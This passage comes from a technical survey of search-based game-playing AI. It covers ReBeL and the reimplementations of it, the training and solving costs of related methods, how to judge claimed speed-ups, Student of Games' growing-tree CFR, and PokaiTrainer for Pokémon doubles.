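The approximate kind is much more practical, but its guarantee is weaker. With a nominal error rate of 5%, it identified a false winner in 10.4% of the simulated matches. When Li and colleagues gave one player a real advantage of 100 mbb, it detected this within 5,000 hands in 81% of matches. It always detected an advantage of 200 mbb, typically after 173 hands. A match like Kim's might take longer, because AIVAT reduced the variance in that match by much less than the median factor of 54 in these data.

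### Independent reimplementations

Nobody knows how exploitable ReBeL's full poker strategy is. Brown and colleagues released their code for Liar's Dice but withheld the poker code, partly because it could help people cheat. ReBeL can compute a strategy for unusual stacks and bet sizes in seconds, while earlier programs need retraining. Outside researchers therefore can't run a stronger LBR against ReBeL or repeat its matches, and they have to build their own versions.

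Li and colleagues tested RL-CFR in 2024. This method learns which bet sizes to include in the search. For each public state, a neural network selects up to three bet sizes in addition to folding, calling and betting everything. Its reward is the increase in expected winnings, as computed by CFR, from using those sizes instead of a standard list. The network uses only public information, so the list of bets stays the same while CFR changes the players' beliefs.

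RL-CFR beat a reimplementation of ReBeL by 64 ± 11 mbb per hand over 600,000 hands, with no increase in solving time. This suggests that replacing ReBeL's hand-picked bet sizes with better ones could improve its play considerably. The result doesn't show that RL-CFR would beat the original ReBeL, because the reimplementation was trained on fewer positions and did worse against Slumbot.

RL-CFR beat Slumbot by 84 ± 17 over more than 250,000 hands, compared with 45 ± 5 for the original ReBeL. This is indirect evidence in RL-CFR's favor, but a strategy that wins by more against one fixed opponent is not necessarily less exploitable.

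BluffJAX compares ReBeL with *neural fictitious self-play*, which trains networks to imitate fictitious play and does no search. The comparison is scored in chips per hand of Texas hold'em, so it has the same limits as any match between programs. Its ReBeL was also the small run with two CFR iterations per subgame. In the Kuhn poker example, after two iterations player 2 calls a bet with the Queen three-quarters of the time on average, instead of one-third. More training would not correct the values from such short searches, so the result is useful mainly as a baseline for users of the library.

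## What training and play cost, and the claimed speed-ups

Other groups' versions of ReBeL are small partly because the original training run was so large. Brown and colleagues generated the poker examples on 90 servers with eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs) each, 720 in all. One machine trained the value network on these examples, which totaled about 4.5 billion.

Brown and colleagues report the machines and number of epochs used to train ReBeL, but not the running time, so the total GPU-hours are unknown. Each week of training would have used about 121,000 GPU-hours. *PokerSkill*, which cites ReBeL, says modern solvers need GPU clusters and months of training, but the published details aren't enough to check whether ReBeL took that long. *PokerSkill* also puts Libratus at more than 15 million core-hours on ordinary processors, compared with over a million for DeepStack and 700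 for Modicum. Core-hours don't convert into GPU-hours at a fixed rate, so ReBeL can't be clearly ranked against these systems.

### Why producing the examples is the bottleneck

Each time the network trains on an example, it does one forward pass and one backward pass. Producing the example takes a whole search, which runs the network at every leaf on every iteration.

In the small version of Liar's Dice, where each player has one four-sided die, there are eight possible bids. The first search looks two actions ahead, and 28 different pairs of bids end at its depth limit. Over 1,024 iterations, the search evaluates 28 × 1,024 = 28,672 leaf positions to produce one training example for the value network.

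CFR also has to run its iterations in order, because each strategy depends on the regrets from the previous iteration. Extra GPUs therefore can't speed up a single search much, but they can run many self-play games in parallel. Brown and colleagues used up to 128 machines to generate data and only one to train, which they attribute to the sequential algorithm and the leaf evaluations.

Smaller games took far less computation. For Liar's Dice, the team used one GPU for training and 60 processor threads to generate data. The network trained on 25.6 million examples, 175 times fewer than in poker.

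### What playing costs

Once the network is trained, ReBeL needs only one search per decision. It runs CFR on a single processor thread and never took more than five seconds for a decision. In self-play it averaged less than two seconds per hand. At that speed, all 7,500 hands against Dong Kim would take about four hours of computing. Libratus, by comparison, used a supercomputer during its matches.

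### The price of keeping every hand separate

Because ReBeL searches only a short way ahead, it must learn values for six kinds of position, compared with DeepStack's three. Its value estimates become accurate first at the end of the hand and then at earlier stages, so each extra stage lengthens the period in which part of the network trains on poor targets.

Each search also does more work because ReBeL does not use even lossless merging, which combines hands that differ only in their suits. Li and Huang measured the effect of merging in Parallel CFR, their real-time poker solver. With lossless merging, one iteration takes 3.5 milliseconds before the flop and about 50 in each later round, where much less merging is possible. Grouping the hands into 50 buckets cuts the total over the four rounds from 157 to 53 milliseconds but loses some accuracy.

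In exchange, ReBeL has no errors from grouping and is less closely tied to poker.

### Cheaper training

TurboReBeL, a 2026 OpenReview preprint by Li and Huang, has "250× accelerated belief learning" in its title. In their paper on Parallel CFR, Li and Huang list it among recent work on speeding up the training of depth-limited solvers. They trained Parallel CFR's own leaf network with the same method, so the method has produced a network that runs in a full poker solver. The experiments in that paper give little evidence of the network's quality, because they measure time per iteration, and their one test of exploitability uses a river position that the solver plays out to the end without a network.

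ReBeL's training compute therefore can't simply be divided by 250. The meaning of that factor would depend on whether the baseline was the original run on 720 GPUs or a smaller copy, such as the one that Li, Fang and Huang trained for RL-CFR. A faster method would also have to reach the same playing strength, because any training run uses less compute if it is stopped early.

Another way to reduce computation is to leave out search altogether. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a HUNL program, trained with VRPO, that picks its bets directly from a network. Training took about 63 hours on four RTX 5090 GPUs, or 252 GPU-hours, and covered about 330 million hands. ReBeL's 720 V100 GPUs would use 252 GPU-hours in 21 minutes, although a V100 is much slower than an RTX 5090.

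The VRPO program beat the 2022 version of Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb per hand over a million hands, which its designers don't consider a decisive win. ReBeL beat the 2018 version by 45 ± 5. The gap is small considering the difference in computing, but beating Slumbot is a modest test by 2026. GTO Wizard beat it by 194 ± 41. *PokerSkill* gives a language model a library of expert-written poker rules, with no poker training or solver. With GPT-5.5, it lost to GTO Wizard by only 57 ± 21. That setup has almost no poker-specific training cost, but this doesn't count the cost of training the language model.

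### Searching a smaller tree

EVPA (Li and Huang, ICLR 2025) shrinks the game tree before CFR starts. A group of neural networks estimates upper and lower limits for the value of each action. The program removes an action if its upper limit is below the lower limit of another action at the same infostate.

Suppose folding a certain hand is worth exactly −1, calling is worth between −0.6 and +0.3, and going all-in is worth between −4 and −1.5. Going all-in can't be the best choice, so CFR never has to examine anything that follows it with that hand. Calling is better than folding even at its lower limit, so folding can't be the best choice either.

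Li and Huang report speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude from this kind of pruning, and a proof that it is sound. In practice, it depends on the networks' limits being right. The program prunes once, before the first iteration, so CFR cannot restore an action that a network undervalued.

EVPA also groups similar hands, by their value at several later decisions. This moves computation from play to preparation. In their 2026 paper on information abstraction, Li and Huang note that EVPA's networks needed training on billions of samples, and they propose WEVA, a method that uses no networks. It runs a few CFR iterations on the ungrouped game, records each hand's value at every decision, groups hands with similar values, and solves the grouped game.

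This works because CFR ranks hands correctly long before it finds a good strategy. In all three test games, the ranking after ten iterations had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000. The extra cost, relative to solving the grouped game, is

$$\frac{W\times H}{T\times K}$$

where W is the number of warm-up iterations, H the number of hands, T the number of main iterations and K the number of buckets. For ten warm-up iterations, 1,081 river hands, 2,000 main iterations and 200 buckets, this comes to 2.7%.

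On ordinary HUNL river positions, the low-compute setting of 200 buckets and ten warm-up iterations had an exploitability of 0.202% of the pot, slightly worse than the 0.189% from grouping hands by their chance of winning. With 500 warm-up iterations, exploitability fell to 0.143%, but by the same formula the warm-up then takes 135% as much computation as the main solve. WEVA has a clearer advantage in a variant with two boards, where a hand's strength is no longer a single number. Ten warm-up iterations gave 0.036% in that variant, compared with 0.181% for grouping by the chance of winning.

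### Parallel CFR

Parallel CFR speeds up each iteration by splitting it into seven stages and spreading the work over five processor threads, while a GPU evaluates the leaves. Li and Huang ran it on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop machine. These are the times for one representative run, in milliseconds.

| Stage | Flop | River |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pass each player's probabilities down the tree | 8.9 | 8.2 |
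| 2. Total them by position, card and hand | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| 3. Compute the opponent's probability of reaching each position, for every hand | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| 4. Value the showdowns | 0 | 10.2 |
| 5. Value the leaves with the network | 11.5 | 0 |
| 6. Carry the values back up the tree | 16.9 | 7.6 |
| 7. Update the regrets | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Whole iteration | 53.7 | 48.6 |

The times in the flop column add up to more than the total because the GPU runs stage 5 while the processor runs stage 3, so the network adds no time on the flop.

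Stage 3 has to allow for the fact that two players can't hold the same card. If a player holds cards a and b, the opponent's hands that contain either card are impossible. Checking every opposing hand against every possible hand would take over a million comparisons per position. The totals from stage 2 reduce this to one short sum per hand:

$$P_{\text{possible}}=P_{\text{all}}-P_a-P_b+P_{ab}$$

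Here P_all is the total probability of all the opponent's hands, and P_a and P_b are the totals for the hands that contain card a and card b. The hand made up of both cards is counted in both P_a and P_b, so the last term adds it back once.

The threads can share the work because the infostates of different hands form separate chains through the tree. The results match those of a single-threaded program. An iteration after the flop takes 160 to 181 milliseconds with one thread and 47 to 54 with five, a speed-up of 3.3 to 3.4 times. Li and Huang say the speed-up falls short of five because memory bandwidth is limited and the threads don't share the leaf evaluation.

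According to the abstract, hundreds of iterations fit within a typical decision time of a few seconds. In the experiments, the largest tree, with stacks 64 times the pot, allows only about a hundred in five seconds, which is barely within the range strong poker programs usually use. Smaller trees do allow hundreds. With stacks 16 times the pot, a flop iteration takes 16 milliseconds, enough for about 310 iterations in five seconds. At four times the pot, it takes under 7 milliseconds, enough for over 700.

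Li and Huang also compared Parallel CFR with PokerRL, an open-source poker solver, on a single river position. They turned off Parallel CFR's pruning, card grouping and depth limit, which PokerRL lacks. In the same time, Parallel CFR reached an exploitability about seven times lower. The equivalent speed-up depends on how quickly the error shrinks with the number of iterations, T. If it shrinks as 1/T, an error seven times lower takes seven times as many iterations, but at CFR's worst-case rate of 1/√T, it takes 49 times as many.

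### CFR on graphics processors

*GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim, 2024) rewrites CFR as matrix operations, which GPUs handle well. Each level of a player's decision tree becomes a matrix. Multiplying by these matrices from the top level to the bottom passes probabilities down the tree, and multiplying in the opposite order passes values back up. Another matrix sums the positive regrets at each decision for regret matching. The method uses more memory than ordinary CFR.

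The measured speed-up depends heavily on which program is used for comparison. Kim's program was up to 401 times faster than OpenSpiel's Python version of CFR and, on a larger set of games, up to 204 times faster than its C++ version. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, raised these figures to 18,889 and 3,413 on seven games. They caution that the method, which works on a complete game tree, doesn't necessarily make larger games solvable.

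OpenSpiel is easy to beat because its CFR code is written more for readability and a wide choice of games than for speed. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that one iteration on Leduc poker takes 139 milliseconds in OpenSpiel's Python version and 1.2 milliseconds in LiteEFG, a C++ program that uses a single processor thread. Switching from OpenSpiel's Python version to LiteEFG therefore gives a 113-fold speed-up on an ordinary processor.

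The GPU-CFR program converts the game once into fixed lists of positions, links and payoffs, with the card probabilities already multiplied into the payoffs. It then processes each level of the tree in one batch. Every iteration performs the same operations in the same order, so the GPU can record the sequence once and replay it with a single command. Individual GPU operations take only microseconds, so earlier programs spent most of their time starting them. On a poker turn position, the new layout made an iteration 19 times faster than in Li and Huang's unoptimised version, and replay made it another 1.6 times faster.

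The table gives the time per iteration in milliseconds. Both GPU programs ran on the same kind of card, an Nvidia A100.

| Game | LiteEFG, one thread | Kim and Sandholm, GPU | GPU-CFR, eight threads | GPU-CFR, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.008 | 9.1 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Leduc poker | 1.2 | 12.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| HUNL river | 16.9 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 0.21 |
| HUNL turn | 102 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 0.40 |
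| Liar's Dice | 103 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 0.56 |
| Battleship | 81 | 14.4 | 3.1 | 0.38 |

The 80-fold speed-up in the paper's title comes from Kuhn poker, the smallest game in the test, where LiteEFG on one thread is 14 times faster than GPU-CFR. On the turn position and in Liar's Dice, GPU-CFR is about 30 times as fast as Kim and Sandholm's program.

Li and Huang's timings in the table only partly support their claim in the GPU-CFR paper that no earlier GPU solver had beaten an efficient program on ordinary processors. On the four games with more than 100,000 histories, Kim and Sandholm's program ran 1.7 to 8.6 times faster than LiteEFG, a general-purpose solver that Li and Huang describe as one of the fastest open-source options. It was slower in every game than the more specialised eight-thread version of GPU-CFR. In the Parallel CFR paper, Li and Huang also call Kim and Sandholm's program much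 slower than PokerRL on a single thread, and point out that it supports neither depth limits nor pruning.

Time per iteration leaves out set-up, which can take longer than the iterations themselves. GPU-CFR needs 4.2 seconds to prepare the turn position and less than half a second to run 1,000 iterations. The whole job takes 4.9 seconds, compared with 11.9 seconds for Kim and Sandholm's 1,000 iterations without any set-up. GPU-CFR is therefore 2.4 times as fast on this measure, compared with 30 times as fast per iteration. Preparation time hardly matters to a researcher who solves the same game many times, but a poker program that meets a new position at every decision might use up most of a five-second limit before the first iteration, unless it could prepare its trees in advance.

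The test positions are also smaller than real ones. In the scaling test on the turn position, each player could hold between 4 and 24 hands, while a real player could hold more than a thousand. But the design suits larger trees, since making the tree 38 times larger only tripled the time per iteration.

### Judging a speed-up

Four questions help to show what a claimed factor is worth:

- Does it apply to training, to play, or to solving a complete small game?
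- Which program is the baseline, and what hardware did it use?
- Did both programs reach the same exploitability?
- Does the method save time that another method has already saved?

In one test, Li and Huang used GPU-CFR to solve a late position from Libratus's games, with the full range of hands and 36 million histories, and reported that it was 870 times faster than LiteEFG.

| Program | Iterations | Seconds | Exploitability (chips) |
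|---|---|---|---|
| LiteEFG | 200 | 2,771 | 12.3 |
| GPU-CFR | 200 | 3.2 | 77.2 |
| GPU-CFR | 1,000 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Kim and Sandholm | 200 | 2.4 | 63.1 |
| Kim and Sandholm | 1,000 | 11.8 | 10.0 |

This position is from the last betting round, which the solver plays out to the end without a value network. The factor is therefore some evidence about late decisions during play, but very little about training a network like ReBeL's.

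The baseline ran on a single processor thread, while GPU-CFR ran on a data-centre GPU. Kim and Sandholm's program, also on a GPU, was faster than GPU-CFR at both iteration counts, and its strategies were slightly less exploitable. Li and Huang explain that nearly all of this tree consists of finished hands, so their level-by-level method can save little work.

The speed-up of 870 is also for equal numbers of iterations, after which LiteEFG's strategy was one-sixth as exploitable as GPU-CFR's. GPU-CFR needed 1,000 iterations, which took 13.9 seconds, to reach a similar quality. The speed-up is then 2,771/13.9, or about 200, which is still large but less than a quarter of the reported one.

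Speed-up factors can be multiplied only if each one measures a further improvement on the same task. On the turn position, GPU-CFR's code on eight threads is 19 times faster than LiteEFG, and moving it to the GPU makes it another 13.5 times faster. The product, 257, matches the measured total. The headline figures for TurboReBeL (250), EVPA (100), Parallel CFR (3.3) and GPU-CFR (80) can't be multiplied, because the first concerns training and the other three concern solving, with different baselines. Parallel CFR's single-thread and five-thread times both already include EVPA's pruning.

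Combining two compatible methods can give less than the product of their separate speed-ups. Parallel CFR's largest tree is 15 times the size of its smallest with the same bet sizes, but a flop iteration takes only eight times as long because the threads are less efficient on small trees. Pruning that made the tree 15 times smaller would therefore make an iteration only about eight times faster.

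Faster tree operations also don't speed up the network. If every processor stage of a flop iteration ran 80 times faster, stages 1, 2, 6 and 7 together would drop from 39.4 milliseconds to 0.5. The 11.5 milliseconds of leaf evaluation, which used to fit inside stage 3, would then take up nearly all of the iteration. The total would fall from 53.7 to 12.0 milliseconds, a speed-up of 4.5 times.

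## Adapting the procedure to games unlike poker

ReBeL searches a fixed distance ahead, which suits poker for reasons that may not hold in other games. When bets are limited to a short list, each decision has at most nine actions. Players take turns and bet in public, so everyone can update their beliefs after every action. The only chance events are deals of cards, and the end of a betting round is a natural place to stop the search. A network can also handle the 1,326 possible hands individually.

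*PokaiTrainer* compares poker with other games to which researchers have applied this kind of search:

| | Go | Scotland Yard | HUNL | Pokémon doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per decision | About 250 | About 10 | A few bet sizes | About 100 per player, 10,000 pairs |
| Who moves | One player | One player | One player | Both at once |
| Chance | None | None | Card deals | 100 to 1,000 outcomes per pair of actions |
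| Hidden information | None | Up to 199 positions | About 1,000 hands | 15 selections of Pokémon, and about 10⁷ stat allocations for each Pokémon |
| Length | About 150 moves | 24 rounds | Up to 4 betting rounds | 5 to 20 turns |

In Scotland Yard, one player moves a fugitive called Mr. X around a map of London, mostly in secret, while the other player's detectives try to catch him.

### Where a fixed depth breaks down

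In a hidden-information game with about 250 moves per turn, as in Go, a search two moves deep ends in about 62,500 positions. With 1,024 iterations, it needs 64 million network evaluations to produce one training example, compared with 28,672 for the small Liar's Dice search. Most of the extra work goes into moves that no good player would consider. Scotland Yard has few moves per turn, but it has no clear point at which to stop the search, and the detectives have to plan several moves ahead to surround an opponent they can't see.

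When both players move at once, the turn can be treated as a table of payoffs, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors, if the program has a value for every position that could follow. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) solves that table by regret matching. Ordinary tree search uses a rule such as UCB (upper confidence bound), which favors actions that have done well so far or have rarely been tried. Convergence proofs for simultaneous moves need a rule whose average regret shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does, and regret matching has this property. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (2013) applies regret matching at every position in the tree, with some random exploration.

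A program could also treat the turn as two secret moves in a row and stop the search only after both moves are public. If the search stopped between the moves, the network would need a separate value for every move the first player might have made.

When a game has very many actions, the search must also limit which ones it considers. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) uses regret matching for a board game in which a player can have up to 10²⁴ options in a turn, by PokaiTrainer's count. Its search considers a few dozen of them.

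Chance events multiply the number of positions again. If each player has 100 actions and each pair of actions has 100 possible outcomes, a single turn leads to a million positions.

### Growing-tree CFR

*Student of Games*, first released in 2021 and published in *Science Advances* in 2023, replaces the fixed subgame with one that grows during the search. Several of DeepStack's designers worked on it. Its search method, *growing-tree CFR*, starts with the current public belief state (PBS) and the positions one move later, and then alternates between two phases:

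1. **Regret updates.** The program runs CFR on the current tree, with a network supplying the values at the leaves.
2. **Expansion.** The program simulates a line of play from the current position until it reaches a public state outside the tree, and adds that state.

Each simulation begins by drawing a full situation, hidden information included, from the current beliefs. At every decision on the way down, the program gives half the weight to CFR's average strategy and half to the action with the highest *PUCT* score, a rule from AlphaGo:

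$$Q(a)+\kappa\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+N_a}$$

Q(a) is the action's estimated value, P(a) the probability the policy network gives it, N the number of earlier visits to this decision, N_a the number of times the search chose the action, and κ a constant. In this invented example κ is 1 and N is 16:

| Action | Q | P | Visits | PUCT score | CFR average | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
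| A | 0.10 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

B scores highest because the search has rarely tried it. The other half of the weight keeps the tree growing below A and C, which CFR's current solution uses often.

In chess and Go, the program adds one new child at a time, because a single best move is enough. In games with hidden information, it adds every child, because good play may require mixing several actions.

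The two settings of a search are the total number of simulations s and the number of simulations per CFR regret update c. The chess program used up to 60,000 simulations, with ten per update. The poker program used only 10 simulations, with 100 regret updates for each, so it spends nearly all its time solving a small tree.

Growing the tree doesn't slow convergence beyond what a fixed tree of the final size would require, provided that the program never removes a public state. After T iterations, a player's average regret is at most

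$$\bar F\,\varepsilon+N_I\,U\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}$$

where F̄ is the average number of leaves, ε the network's error at a leaf, N_I the number of the player's infostates inside the final tree, U the largest difference in value between two strategies, and A the largest number of actions. Both terms get larger as the tree grows, so the bound doesn't explain why a bigger tree should help. In tests on Leduc poker and a small Scotland Yard map, more simulations did lower exploitability.

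The proof also needed a better definition of network error. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies has secretly chosen Heads with probability 0.501. Player 2's only optimal response is to always play Tails, which makes player 1's two choices worth −1 and +1. Under DeepStack's definition, a network that returns (0, 0) has an error of 2, the sum of the two absolute differences. But those values are exactly right if player 2 chooses each side half the time, which lowers player 2's expected payoff by only 0.002. The new definition measures how closely the values match those of some nearly optimal strategy, so this network has almost no error.

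The main drawback is computation time, which grows with the square of the number of iterations because every iteration revisits the whole tree. In chess and Go, the program can evaluate each position once and store its value, but with hidden information the network has to evaluate every leaf again on each iteration.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) modifies the expansion step for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Its one-sided version expands fewer positions and may never explore some parts of the tree.

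### Re-solving when moves are hidden

Like DeepStack, Student of Games uses a resolving game to play safely. DeepStack can look up the opponent's values in its previous search, because poker players see every bet and the search always reaches the opponent's next action. But in Scotland Yard, the current public state may be missing from the previous search tree.

The program then goes back to the closest earlier state that the tree did include. It builds a single branch from there to the current state, treats every move off that branch as a leaf, and grows the tree only below the current state. The exploitability of the whole procedure is at most

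$$(5D+2)\left(F\varepsilon+N_I\,U\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right)$$

where D is the number of times the program re-solves and F now limits the number of leaves. With 24 re-solves the factor in front is 122, so long games need more accurate values for the same guarantee.

### Sound self-play

Each of ReBeL's self-play searches ends with values for its root, which become a training example. Student of Games produces its value examples in separate searches. Its self-play searches use the network to evaluate many leaf PBSs, and the program adds a few of these to a queue. Other processes take each queued PBS, run a new growing-tree search from it, and store the resulting values as a training example. Some of the leaves evaluated in these new searches also join the queue. The procedure is called *sound self-play* because each search re-solves from the previous one, so that two searches in a game don't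 follow different equilibria.

In poker, the program saves an average of 0.9 questions per self-play search, and solving each one leads to an average of 0.1 more. This adds one extra search for each self-play search, so producing value examples roughly doubles the number of searches. The policy network learns from the strategies that the self-play searches find.

Student of Games can also train its values on the final result of each game, but it did so only in Go, where it used no re-solved questions. In chess, poker and Scotland Yard, it relied entirely on re-solving. In a separate Go experiment that included recursive questions, its best version finished 1,406 rating points behind the best AlphaZero, compared with 1,169 when it trained on results alone. The two tournaments had different entrants, so this is only weak evidence that results are the better target in Go.

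### Results in four games

Chess and Go ratings are in Elo points, where a lead of 400 means an expected score of about 91%. Each pair of programs played 200 games. The weakest program in each game has a rating of zero.

| Chess | Elo | Go | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 60,000 simulations | 592 | AlphaZero, 16,000 simulations | 3,139 |
| Stockfish 8, 16 threads, 4 seconds | 530 | AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 2,875 |
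| Student of Games, 60,000 simulations | 420 | Student of Games, 16,000 simulations | 1,970 |
| Stockfish 8, 4 threads, 1 second | 382 | Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 869 |
| Stockfish 8, 1 thread, 0.1 seconds | 0 | GnuGo | 0 |

In chess, Student of Games trails AlphaZero by a gap that corresponds to scoring about 27% against it. In Go, it won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero with 8,000 simulations. The Student of Games paper estimates that the program plays Go at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional, and suggests that tree search may be more efficient than CFR when no information is hidden.

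In poker, Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb per hand over 3.1 million hands. The ±3 is a 95% interval according to the paper's text but one standard error according to its results table, so the margin is either 4.6 or 2.3 standard errors above zero. ReBeL beat an earlier version of Slumbot by 45 ± 5. Student of Games could use only one bet size per hand, drawn at random between half the pot and the whole pot, which probably explains part of the difference. It won 434 ± 9 against a local best response that could only fold or call, which is a weak test of exploitability.

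Scotland Yard is the most interesting result because the game combines secret moves with long-range planning. Student of Games won 55% of 2,000 games against PimBot, the strongest earlier program, even though PimBot ran 10 million simulations per move and Student of Games ran only 400. PimBot guesses the hidden information and then searches as if the guess were true. A related method, Information Set Monte Carlo tree search, lost at least 0.465 chips per hand to a perfect opponent in Leduc poker, even with 10,000 simulations per decision. So beating PimBot doesn't show that a program is close to equilibrium, and nobody has measured either program against strong human players.

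### What each design gains over ReBeL's

| Choice | ReBeL | Student of Games | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the search | Fixed depth | Grows towards likely play | Copes with many moves and any time limit | Work grows with the square of the iterations |
| Policy network | Optional | Guides the expansion | Skips poor moves | A good move the network dislikes may enter the tree late |
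| Safety in play | Random iteration | Resolving game | Plays the average strategy | Extra constraints on the search |
| Value examples | Roots of self-play searches | Re-solved leaves | Trains on positions the search needs | Extra searches |

Student of Games also argues that ReBeL must use the same search in play as in training, while its own program can search much longer during a match. Theorem 3 requires only accurate values at every leaf, however, so ReBeL could in principle search longer too. A longer search may reach beliefs that self-play never covered, but both programs have that risk.

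For two-player poker, the results support ReBeL's simpler search over that of the more general program. Growing the tree helps when a fixed subgame would be too wide or would stop at an arbitrary point.

### PokaiTrainer: hidden worlds and joint actions

Max Yu developed PokaiTrainer, which plays the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon. Each player brings six Pokémon, secretly chooses four, and starts with two on the field. On every turn, both players choose a move or a switch for each of their active Pokémon, and then all the actions take effect.

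Yu tested it with open team sheets, which reveal everything about the six Pokémon except how their stat points are allocated. The two Pokémon in reserve and the opponent's choice for the current turn also stay hidden.

A *world* is one possible selection of four Pokémon. There are 15 worlds before the battle, and at most six once the opponent's first two Pokémon appear. The value network returns one number per world, far fewer than the 1,326 in poker. Each Pokémon also has about ten million possible stat allocations, so the program keeps only a few likely ones for each and stores them inside every world as a weighted mixture. After a turn, it replays the same actions with each allocation and raises the weight of those that make the observed damage and move order more likely.

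The program also assumes that the opponent knows its own reserves and stats. This makes its play cautious, but only the opponent's private information needs separate strategies. Each turn then has the value

$$V=\max_{x}\;\sum_{w} b(w)\,\min_{y_w}\,E_w(x,y_w)$$

where b(w) is the probability of world w, x the program's strategy, y_w the opponent's strategy in that world, and E_w the program's average result from that world's payoff table. The program has one strategy for all worlds, and the opponent has a separate one for each.

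As an invented example, suppose the program can use a strong attack or a safe one. In world A, the opponent has a reserve Pokémon immune to the strong attack, and in world B they don't.

| Program's payoff | A: opponent stays | A: opponent switches | B: opponent stays | B: opponent switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Safe attack | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

If the program uses the strong attack with probability p, it earns p in world B. In world A, the opponent can limit it to the smaller of p and 1 − 2p. When world A has probability 1/2, the best p is 1/3, which earns 1/3 on average. When world A has probability 0.2, the program does best by always using the strong attack, which earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average even though an opponent in world A will switch every time. CFR finds such strategies by keeping one set of regrets for the program and one for the opponent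 in each world.

### Chance events and the search budget

An attack has 16 possible damage rolls and may also miss, land a critical hit or cause a side effect. With up to four attacks in a turn, one pair of actions can have thousands of outcomes. Sampling them is slow and misses rare ones, so Yu wrote a battle simulator that follows all the outcomes at once and splits the position only when a difference matters, for instance when some damage rolls knock out a Pokémon and others don't.

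In a test on 500 opening turns, this took 1 millisecond per pair of actions, keeping at most 32 outcomes, and assigned 0.7% of the probability to the wrong outcomes. Replaying the turn 256 times on Pokémon Showdown, the standard simulator, took 509 milliseconds and assigned 2.6% to the wrong outcomes. During training, the program kept at most eight outcomes, which covered 97% of the probability.

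Even this leaves many positions. Beyond the current turn, the program keeps 16 joint actions per player, so each turn has 256 pairs of actions and up to 2,048 outcomes. Each outcome may need values for six worlds. The program grows the tree with the same half-and-half rule as Student of Games but limits total computation instead of the number of positions. A full turn counts as 1 unit and a forced switch as 0.01, multiplied by the number of worlds. The training limit rose from 8 to 32 units.

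Choosing the 16 actions well is hard because each joint action combines choices for two Pokémon. In recorded ladder games, the 16 included the opponent's choice for a single Pokémon 97% of the time, but the actual pair of choices only 64% of the time.

### How PokaiTrainer departs from its predecessors

Yu lists these changes to ReBeL and Student of Games:

- **Turns and chance.** Each decision is a payoff table for simultaneous moves, and the simulator lists the chance outcomes exactly.
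- **Budget.** Expansion stops after a set amount of computing.
- **Value targets.** If the search values the true world at +0.2 and the program goes on to win (+1), the target for that world is the average, +0.6. Other worlds keep the search's values, because the game never tested them.
- **Extra examples.** The program trains on positions inside each search, up to 96 per decision, where Student of Games solves its saved questions again.
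- **Unusual positions.** Once per game, the program copies the battle, changes something such as a Pokémon's health, and plays the altered battle to the end.

Training also started from a network trained to imitate human play in 122,804 games, whereas ReBeL learned poker from scratch. Yu didn't compare this with training from scratch.

PokaiTrainer also differs in safety. After each opposing action, it updates its beliefs as if the opponent had followed the strategy from its own last search, with a lower limit so that one unexpected action can't rule out a world. This is a softened form of unsafe search. It uses neither a resolving game nor ReBeL's random iteration, so neither program's guarantee covers it.

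### Playing strength and compute

Self-play took about 250 GPU-hours across ten L40S graphics processors, and network training took about 15 hours on an A100. The network has 5.4 million parameters.

On Pokémon Showdown's public ladder, the program played 150 best-of-three sets against people with an average rating of about 1,320. It won 89, or 59%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 67%. Its rating settled between 1,350 and 1,400 and peaked at 1,492, which briefly put it in the top 500. This is solid play but far from the superhuman results in poker. Raising the median time per decision from 2.7 to 23 seconds made no clear difference on the ladder, although in testing the version that searched longer had won about 60% of games against the version that searched for less time.

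The search matters more than the network's own choice of moves. A simple program that looked one turn ahead and counted material beat every version of the policy network playing alone, winning 71% of the games overall.

To test whether computing an equilibrium helps, Yu replaced CFR with *decoupled UCT*, in which each player applies a UCB rule separately. The two versions were evenly matched over 2,048 games. Yu then let an opponent see the program's strategy and the true world. The opponent chose the best reply within the program's payoff tables. The table gives this opponent's win rates over 256 games each, where 50% means it found nothing to exploit.

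| How the program picks its action | With CFR | With decoupled UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the full strategy | 49.6% | 83.6% |
| Favors likely actions (ladder setting) | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Always takes the likeliest action | 77.7% | 74.6% |

CFR protects the program only if the program picks its actions at random, using the probabilities in the solution. The test also can't detect mistakes in the payoff tables, such as missing actions or wrong network values. The value network's estimates were still too high early in battles, and eight more rounds of training did not measurably improve play.

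### Choices for a new game

Anyone adapting the procedure should first count the private states that fit one public state, because the network needs a value for each. The programs described here handled 15, 199 and 1,326 such states. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues report in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (2026) that Stratego has so many that established search methods become ineffective.

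If the count is manageable, other features of the game determine the design:

| Decision | Feature that settles it | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the search | Number of actions and natural stopping points | Fixed depth if there are few actions and clear stages, otherwise a growing tree |
| Treatment of a turn | Whether players move at once | A payoff table solved by regret matching if they do |
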